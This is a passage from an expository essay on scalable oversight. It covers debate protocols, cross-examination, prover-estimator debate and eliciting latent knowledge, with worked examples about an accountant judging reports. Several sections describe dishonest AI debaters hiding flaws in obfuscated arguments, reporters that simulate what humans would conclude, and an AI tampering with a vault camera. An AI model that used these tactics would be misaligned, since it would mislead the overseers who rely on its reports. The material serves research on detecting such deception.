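where the second step is the data processing inequality itself. The most that any amount of helpful processing can do is close the gap between what the reader gets from the raw item and what the item contains. A company report that carries 0.53 bits about the warehouse stock might give the accountant 0.1 bits if she only has time to skim it. A model's summary could bring her closer to 0.53 bits, but no summary of the report can take her past that. If the question is whether the report's figures add up, I(V;X) equals H(V), and good enough processing could take her all the way to certainty.

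The measure also reflects which direction of a calculation is hard, unlike mutual information, which is the same in both directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. For a reader limited to fast methods, the primes therefore contain far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version, which measures how much the item helped the reader with one particular answer. The score can be negative, for example, when a persuasive report leads the accountant to a wrong verdict she would have avoided by going with the base rate.

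The definition has a gap, however, because F restricts the methods a reader may use but doesn't account for the work of finding the best one. A method with "2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite" written into it answers instantly and would belong to almost any F, but it took mathematicians from 1644 to 1876 to learn that this was the right answer to write in.

### Randomness and structure

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this objection and propose a measure that covers the cost of learning as well as the cost of predicting. Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then transmits the data in a code that uses fewer bits for whatever P considers likely. P has to run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that makes the total shortest, that is,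 the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the possible datasets. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, written S_T(X). It measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can find. The second part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X), which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

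A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a short program can assign the same probability to every sequence. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

Their clearest theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The output of a good generator looks so much like coin tosses that no fast test can tell the two apart, except with a tiny advantage ε(k). Shannon entropy cannot grow here, since the seed determines the output, so it stays at or below k bits. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

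H_poly(output) − H_poly(seed) > n − k − nε(k) − c,

where c is a constant. If ε(k) is small enough to ignore, a generator that turns 256 bits into a million raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly 999,744 bits, without any input besides the seed.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose some fast program P could compress the output by at least t bits, meaning that it gives the output a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so P can do this for at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n strings of length n, and real coin tosses produce one of these with probability at most 2^−t. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, checking whether P compresses a string by at least t bits would be a fast test of this kind, and a good generator allows none. Adding up over all values of t shows that P can save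 only a couple of bits on average, plus nε(k).

The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that good generators exist, though most of modern cryptography does too. It also shows an increase in the wrong kind of information for an evaluator. The observer ends up with a long string that it can't predict, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the string has almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing in it to learn. They also prove that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's length. But that proof works by counting and doesn't identify an example, and they acknowledge that logarithmic growth allows only a very modest amount of structure. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

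The main experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and at every step one of 256 possible rules sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with a random row of 64 cells, ran it for 1,000 steps to get past the unrepresentative beginning, and recorded the result as X. They recorded the row 48 steps later as Y. They then trained language models of various sizes to predict Y from X, and estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy from the training runs. X determines Y, so H(Y|X) is zero for every rule, just as it is for the primality of Cole's number.

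| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Models quickly learned to predict Y | Low | Low |
| 30 | Models made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Models kept improving slowly as computation increased | Medium | High |

Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and Rule 30 produces what looks like noise. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, which a model can learn to recognise. The three programs are almost identical and use the same amount of computation, but only Rule 54 produces much that is worth learning. Computation can create structure for a limited observer, but more computation does not guarantee any. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that language models training on their own output need data that is neither too simple nor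 too hard for them.

A further experiment with rule 54 bears more directly on chains of evaluators. Some models had to predict the row 64 steps later in one go, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct models did better, and they improved by learning more about the moving shapes. Above a certain amount of computation, models that wrote out 16 rows, one for every four steps, suddenly overtook them. These models also had much lower epiplexity, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly and no longer needed to know about the shapes. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage. Splitting up the hard computation helped here only when the pieces were small enough and there was enough computation to complete them all.

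Finzi and colleagues see the same creation of structure in AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from little more than the rules. They also tested whether structure helps with judging. They trained models on online chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Both formats contain the same Shannon information. The position-first format is harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the game reached that position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the position-first format were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

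That is only one game, and epiplexity measures how much structure a model has found, regardless of what that structure is about. An evaluator could read the accountant's reports, learn a great deal about how companies phrase bad news, and still be no better at judging mergers. Estimates of epiplexity are also rough. Finzi and colleagues give two methods, and one typically gives a figure several times higher than the other, although they mostly rank datasets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally provides the easily computed signal needed to train a model directly for more structure.

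*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the idea to physics, where running a simulation makes implicit structure usable by learners with limited computing power. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* is far more sceptical about self-improvement, but accepts that a better procedure can make more of the existing information accessible.

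### The limits that remain

When the item itself determines the answer, an evaluator is limited by how much computation it can do. The smaller of Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721, so finding it by trying odd divisors one by one takes about 97 million divisions, which is impractical by hand but quick for a computer. Any prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134, which reduces the candidates to about 1.4 million.

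The computation required can rise very steeply, however. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed an RSA challenge based on a 129-digit number whose smaller factor has 64 digits. Trying odd divisors one by one would have taken more than 10⁶³ divisions. About 600 people pooled their computers over the internet and factored it in April 1994 with a much better method, after roughly eight months of work. The number had determined its factors from the start, but finding them took better algorithms and more computers.

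Another of Finzi and colleagues' experiments shows the effects of both missing information and missing computation. They ran rule 30 for only four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid the first h cells from the model, with h up to five. The model's remaining uncertainty about the result settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum, and neither more training nor a larger model reduced it further. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model had to try all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells. An evaluator with more compute can't remove the h bits of uncertainty, which are the kind of limit the sceptic has in mind, but it can reach the minimum when a weaker evaluator can't.

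The sceptic's claim that no later evaluator can beat the accountant at checking whether the reports agree is therefore about how quickly and carefully the evaluators work. It might be true if the later evaluators were slower or more careless than she is, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Checking an answer also often takes much less work than finding it. Cole's audience, for example, could check his factorization with a single multiplication.

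Some questions have a definite answer that no procedure can reliably find. Whether a computer program will ever stop depends only on the program and its input, so the conditional entropy is zero here as well. Suppose an evaluator D could read any program and always report correctly whether it stops. Somebody could then write a program that runs D on its own text, then runs forever if D reports that it stops and stops if D reports that it doesn't. D would be wrong about that program, so no such D exists. A chain of AI systems that gets nothing from outside is one large program, and adding more levels won't make it right about every program.

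This limit doesn't keep the chain of evaluators at the human's level, because as far as anyone knows, people can't decide every case either. Running programs for longer confirms more of the ones that stop, and cleverer proofs settle more of the ones that don't. Each evaluator can therefore improve on the one before, with no best evaluator at the end. In practice, a reviewer who can't tell whether an arbitrary program is safe can often avoid the limit by accepting only programs simple enough to analyse.

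An evaluator may be unable to prove a verdict that is almost certainly right. If someone records 10,000 coin tosses, the chance that any program of 9,900 bits or fewer could print the sequence is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Yet the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent system of axioms has some length L, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string needs a program longer than L. An evaluator that has to prove its verdicts could therefore never certify the sequence as incompressible, but one that accepts overwhelming odds could do so at once if it knew that the sequence came from coin tosses.

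## Weak judges who check answers they could not find

On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. According to the conjecture, it also sends distant points to different places, and another polynomial map can undo it.

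Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample, a map from three-dimensional space to itself. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by putting the numbers into the formulas. For example, the last formula, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second point. The mathematician Terence Tao called the verification "extremely quick" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero, while each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

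Readers can accept the result without trusting Fable, because the arithmetic refutes the conjecture no matter who proposed the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Complexity theory puts questions with answers like this in a class called NP. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a procedure can answer. NP contains those where every "yes" has a *witness*, a text of polynomial length that such a procedure can check. For example, the question of whether a number has a factor below some limit is in NP, because the factor is a witness. (Strictly, the classes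 apply to families of questions of growing length, not to a single conjecture, but the three points work in the same way.) Most computer scientists believe that for some questions in NP no polynomial-time procedure can find the witnesses, though nobody has proved it.

A witness for "yes" doesn't help when the answer is "no". If the Jacobian conjecture had been true in three dimensions, no list of points could have shown it. The accountant has the same difficulty with a claim that the merger plan has no serious flaw, because someone can show her a flaw but the absence of flaws has no obvious witness.

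### Debate, move by move

A second AI system can help by looking for the flaw. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

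In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no further reply, Bali wins. The judge only has to decide how long a passport takes, without comparing beaches, prices or other destinations. The full reason for the answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. A debate follows a single branch of it, and the judge can rely on that branch because either side would have taken a different one if it led to a win.

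Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H. Without debaters, H can answer a question q only if it is in P. If one debater supplies a witness x, the answer is "yes" when

∃x H(q, x),

meaning that some x makes H accept. These are the questions in NP. If a second debater can respond with any y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

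so x has to survive every possible reply. "This destination beats all the others" has this form. Each further statement adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

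Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. By an older result, every such problem has a formula of this kind that is true exactly when the answer is "yes". The debaters play a game on that formula. If it is true, the debater arguing for "yes" has an opening move from which it can win however the opponent plays. If it is false, the opponent can always win.

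A computer can reuse memory but not time, so PSPACE is very large. It contains all of NP, because a computer can try one witness after another, erasing each before it tries the next. It also contains perfect play in games with a limited number of moves, and the simulation of a process for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of the process's state stays short.

Counting is another example. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count that far. The debater has to split its total, and gives 41,538 for the lower half of the range and 36,961 for the upper half. The judge checks that these add up. Because the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks the upper one. The debater splits that half again, and after about 20 splits only one number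 is left, which the judge tests. A hundred splits would cover more than 10³⁰ numbers.

Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect trained AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In practice, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

### One wrong step in a million

The judge's time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly. The paper keeps this number low through *cross-examination*, in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error.

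The computation is written as a circuit of small steps called gates. Each gate turns two bits into one, for instance by giving 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. One debater, the proposer, writes down the output of every gate. The other, the critic, either accepts the result or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's output and two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

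If the final answer is wrong, the critic always has a faulty gate to point to. If every gate obeyed its rule, the first gates' outputs would be right, because their inputs come from the question itself. The gates that use those outputs would then be right too, and so on up to the final answer. If the proposer has made no mistake, any accusation fails when the judge checks the gate.

For a function f that a circuit can compute, the number of bits read is at most

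log₂(size) + 3,

where size is the number of gates. A circuit of 2²⁰ gates has 1,048,576 of them. The judge needs 20 bits to read which gate the critic has picked, one for its output and two for its inputs. That makes 23 bits, out of more than a million that the proposer wrote. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit, so a trillion gates would need 43.

The same trick works on the judge of any other debate. Judging is a computation, so the proposer can write that out too and let the critic look for a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. They also prove that the judge can't manage with many fewer. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can read from at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible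 debates. If every bit of a million-bit question matters, the judge must be able to read any of them, which requires reading at least about 20 bits per debate.

These figures leave out the work of the debaters, whom Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume to be all-powerful.

### When human judgement is one of the steps

A gate has a fixed rule, but much of the work people want judged includes steps that depend on someone's opinion, such as "leave out studies with clear methodological flaws". In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box, which answers questions but whose workings can't be analysed. Some famous methods for letting a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful prover can't be used here, because the theorems behind them fail once a computation includes a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues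 show that a weak checker can still verify such computations if two provers compete.

Suppose the accountant could settle the merger question by ruling on 10,000 claims in the forty reports and combining her rulings by a fixed procedure. At 15 minutes a claim, that would take her more than a year of work. Instead, the proposer predicts all 10,000 rulings and writes out the procedure with the predictions filled in. The critic then points to one prediction, and the accountant rules only on that claim.

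Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a constant number of real human judgements is enough to check a computation of T steps, however large T is. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, on the order of T log T steps, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call the method *doubly efficient* because it limits both the human judgements and the honest debater's computation. The AI system can also find the solution itself, as long as it can write out an argument that people could in principle check in full.

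People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. In one example, the proposer is an AI system reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

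This version works only if small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the result. If no probability is off by more than ε, the chance of a final "yes" must change by at most Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Its constants were chosen to make the proof work, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different ones in a computer-checked version.

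### Where the information comes from

In the debate about a million gates, the critic writes 20 of the 23 bits that the judge reads. The other three come from the proposer, or from the question if the gate takes its inputs from there. The judge supplies the gate's rule and makes the comparison.

The judge's verdict depends on whether one gate's output follows from its inputs, and so on what the debaters worked out from the question, not on any guess the judge made beforehand. With good play, the verdict carries a full bit of information about the answer, even if the judge's guess had only a 50% chance of being right. That guess would carry no information about the answer, and neither would a verdict based only on it. The data processing inequality allows the full bit because the question determines the answer.

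The 23 bits would be of little use without the critic's incentives. If one gate obeys its rule, that is evidence about the other million only if the critic would have pointed to a faulty gate had there been one.

The accountant contributes more in her debate, because the target now depends on her. Let V be whether the plan passes when the procedure uses her rulings on all 10,000 claims. The reports alone don't determine V, since two accountants might rule differently. The debaters can know how she would rule only from her earlier judgements or from what they have learned about people like her. The inequality does apply to that knowledge. If those sources contain no information about how she would treat an unusual lease, the debaters can't work it out with any amount of computation, although they can still ask her that one question.

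The debate can still reach a much better verdict than she would by skimming the plan, but at best it will match the conclusion she would reach after more than a year of work. If her 10,000 rulings would lead to the wrong conclusion about the merger, a perfect debate will too.

Debate can't supply missing facts, either. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a model in which debaters can reveal only individual features of the world, and the judge can verify one of them. If the answer depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds leads to the truth, because either side can reveal them all. In a shorter debate, the error can be large.

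For example, the question might be whether an odd number of a million switches are on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who sees only some of the switches still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly. In cross-examination, the proposer also writes down whether the running total is odd or even after each switch, and the critic points to one wrong entry. The judge then needs 23 bits again: 20 for the entry's location, two for whether the running total is odd or even before and after that switch, and one for the switch itself. Most of the saving comes from letting the debaters make claims about intermediate results, which the judge can check against each other.

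### Judges who get steps wrong

All these guarantees assume that the judge gets the last step right. An accountant who is right about 99% of claims won't necessarily be right in 99% of debates, because the debaters choose which claim she sees. If they can predict her mistakes, a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the debate towards them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether doubly-efficient debate can work with a judge who answers some questions incorrectly.

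Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that a judge's occasional errors can cause many more mistakes during training. In their model, the debaters never see the right answers and have to learn them from the judge's verdicts. For any constant d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that a learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 10, 100 misjudged rounds could cause something like 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each attempt, 100 wrong answers need not cause many more than 100 mistakes in the long run.

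### Flaws that nobody can find

The critic must also be able to find the error. In the million-gate debate, it can redo the computation and compare the two versions line by line. But when an argument is too long to write out, the debaters explore only the parts they choose to discuss.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false and the argument must therefore contain a flaw, but neither knows where it is. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could make the same reply to a long argument that is sound, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

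The proposer can build such an argument with simple logic. Suppose it has to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The critic knows this but can't tell which step to attack. The proposer can defend each step in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false. A critic who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

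Another example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that fast tests show is composite. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. To know which half of the claim is false, the critic would need to know something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would fool a judge, since a search for factors looks very different from an honest proof.

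Their experiments with human debaters on physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every problem they studied. Honest arguments were long too. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to rule for the honest side.

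Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use randomness and can occasionally be wrong. MA is far below PSPACE, and the judge would again be limited to answers whose whole justification a debater could write out.

### Probabilities in place of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the honest side to win without finding the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round the estimate is compared with a human judgement. The prover earns points in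 proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it got the direction right.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which it is. The estimator can be certain that exactly one is false while giving each a 90% chance of being true. The prover most likely picks a true subclaim, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides another flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to about one percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find itself.

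Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't reliably tell from the truth, and that this takes effort comparable to the prover's. How comparable depends on the number of subclaims, q, because the bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The method also makes it harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can give each a 90% chance and claim that one of them is false. The honest prover can show only that each estimate is slightly too low. To win, it needs an argument whose conclusion remains likely when a few subclaims are slightly in doubt, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has at most a probability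 ε of being wrong.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour. The argument is therefore 4-stable. A proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right is only 1,000-stable, because one error anywhere ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check mathematical proofs and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

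An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can find a stable argument and knows the answers to all its subclaims. The estimator's guarantee doesn't need stability, so the method errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the original version obtained stability by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, although nobody can verify their independence. The definition in the July 2026 revision allows the errors to coincide in any way. The revision also corrects an error in the main theorem.

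### Arguments that are too fragile

The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and its best strategy depends on what the prover does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method that covers the same stable problems and works on every individual question. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further.

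Suppose the proposer again says that two thirds of the studies support a claim, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the studies it cites in support must be wrong or misdescribed. A critic who checks one at random has at least a 25% chance of catching an error, and one who checks ten has about a 94% chance. The rules don't allow arguments whose result a single error could change. If the proposer said that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, one false citation could change the result, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

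If the proposer's claim is false half the time, and a critic has exactly a 25% chance of catching an error when it is false, one check provides about 0.14 bits of information about whether the claim is true. Ten checks provide about 0.84 bits. If an obfuscated argument has one flaw in 1,024 steps, each check gives the judge almost no information, even though the question may completely determine the argument's conclusion.

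If subclaims are split in turn, for d levels in all, the critic's chance of ending at an error is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, even if every claim has 99 parts and there are about 9.5 billion final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. A better method would have to use some known structure in how people judge.

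### Learning to play well

A winning strategy is useful only if training finds it. Li and colleagues expect their method to be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, because in their method the honest strategy is best whatever the opponent does. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI systems in prover-estimator debates and found that the systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

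Lechner and colleagues also question the assumption, made in most of the theory of debate, that AI systems will surpass people mainly in computation. They think it more likely that the systems will have learned facts about the world that people haven't. Barnes and Christiano were similarly concerned that an expert can have good reason to be 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. An AI system that has studied thousands of mergers might correctly predict that this one will fail but have no step-by-step argument to show the accountant.

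## Evidence that does not pass through the human

An AI system that has studied thousands of mergers may have information about the accountant's merger that isn't in the forty reports or in anything she has written. The sceptic's second premise was that later evaluators learn about the target only from the item and the human. Few real helpers satisfy this premise, because most have side channels. A language model has read more text than the people who grade it, a web search returns court filings the accountant has never seen, and a sensor can record the temperature of a warehouse she has never visited.

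Let A be a helper's evidence and H the accountant's verdict. The chain rule from the theorem's proof gives the information in both together:

I(V;H,A) = I(V;H) + I(V;A|H).

The last term, the helper's contribution, is zero in the sceptic's chain. Suppose again that the accountant is right 80% of the time about whether the stock is in the warehouse, so her verdict carries 0.28 bits. A clerk who counts the stock is right 95% of the time, and his errors are independent of hers. Together their verdicts carry 0.77 bits, so the clerk contributes 0.49. Anyone who has both verdicts should follow the clerk's when they disagree, which makes them right 95% of the time instead of 80%.

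### Instruments and calculators

Some tools are useful without being side channels. A calculator that adds up the figures in a report gives a total that the report already determined, so its contribution, I(V;A|X,H), is zero once the identity includes the item X. A laboratory test of whether a drum in the warehouse contains the solvent named on its label is a side channel, because the result depends on the drum. Someone locked in a room with the item, the human's judgements and unlimited time could reproduce the calculator's total but not the laboratory's result.

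The discovery of Neptune involved both computation and new evidence. As Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, astronomers used observations they already had to compute the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle used a telescope, which was a side channel, to see the planet about one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that sends its operator the same camera and laser-scanner feeds that its AI system uses. The operator can't interpret the laser readings, so the system may judge the shapes of objects much better than the operator can, without having any extra evidence.

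Many tools supply both computation and evidence. Running a self-contained program on a fixed input is pure computation, but a program that fetches today's exchange rate from a bank's server also brings in evidence. Testing code against an outside payment service gives evidence about how the service behaves, which the code doesn't determine. A web search that finds the factors of a large number only saves computation, while one that finds a lawsuit against the company supplies evidence. A language model learns both facts and inference skills from its training text, and its answer may not show which it used.

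### What reaches the judge

The chain-rule identity assumes that the judge has A itself, but she usually has only the helper's report of it. Suppose a helper knows whether the stock is there, which is a full bit of information, but tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the truth or lie. Its report then carries no information, and the accountant is still right 80% of the time. If the helper tells the truth three times in four, its report carries 0.19 bits. That could change her confidence, but it can't raise her accuracy above 80%, because she should still trust her own verdict whenever the two disagree.

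The accountant could recover the whole bit if she could tell the honest reports from the false ones, because a known lie about a yes-or-no question is as informative as the truth. If she can't tell them apart, a better-informed helper may not improve her verdicts at all.

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate and iterated amplification, described a version of this problem, which he called *inaccessible information*. Information is accessible, in his sense, if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. For instance, people can train a model to predict what Alice will say and compare its predictions with her words. The model may come to represent her thoughts in detail, because that helps it predict her words. But nobody can check what it says she is thinking, so training can reward only answers that seem plausible and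 consistent. A model can earn that reward by giving the answers its trainers would most like to hear.

Christiano worried more about something like human intuition than about scientific theories, which are usually simple. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but have no argument for this beyond a good record of similar hunches. A forecast from the system that has studied thousands of mergers is at least partly accessible, since people can wait a few years to see how each merger turns out and then decide how far to trust the next forecast. But they may never find out whether a company's managers are hiding something today. Christiano thought it unlikely that amplification or debate would be enough on its own, because some of what the models have learned would never come out in the process.

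### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the problem more precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of these actions stop a thief. Others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting footage looks just as good.

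The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that footage correctly, so the information people need is somewhere inside it. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an added component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The natural approach is to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

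Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and reports whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The reporters give different answers when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when people need an honest reporter.

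A human simulator recreates the sceptic's Markov chain even though the system has a side channel. Its answer depends on the diamond only through the footage and the actions, so it gives no new information about the diamond to a person who has already studied both. More cameras could help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera.

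Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about this difficulty. In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can mark its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward correct answers about it. An honest system would give its best estimate, while another might give whatever answer the evaluation process would mark as true. If the marking in training is always correct, both systems get full marks. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

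The theorem concerns only certainty, so it leaves open how likely training is to produce the honest system. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which a smaller auditor model used such methods to try to discover what a more capable model was keeping secret. The auditor succeeded significantly more often with readings of the larger model's internal activity than when it saw only a prompt and response. Readings from the same model before it had learned the secret gave no benefit, which suggests that the auditor was using real traces of the secret. The researchers could check the auditor's answers because they had planted the secret, but nobody would have an answer to check against in the diamond case.

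*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight quality, then asking it for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator that nobody has.

### Judges who can't read the story

In experiments, researchers often create a side channel by hiding a text from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with questions about science-fiction stories. Two AI debaters had read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge hadn't read it, but software marked each quotation that appeared in the text. For comparison, Khan and colleagues used *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question it. The assigned answer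 was right half the time.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
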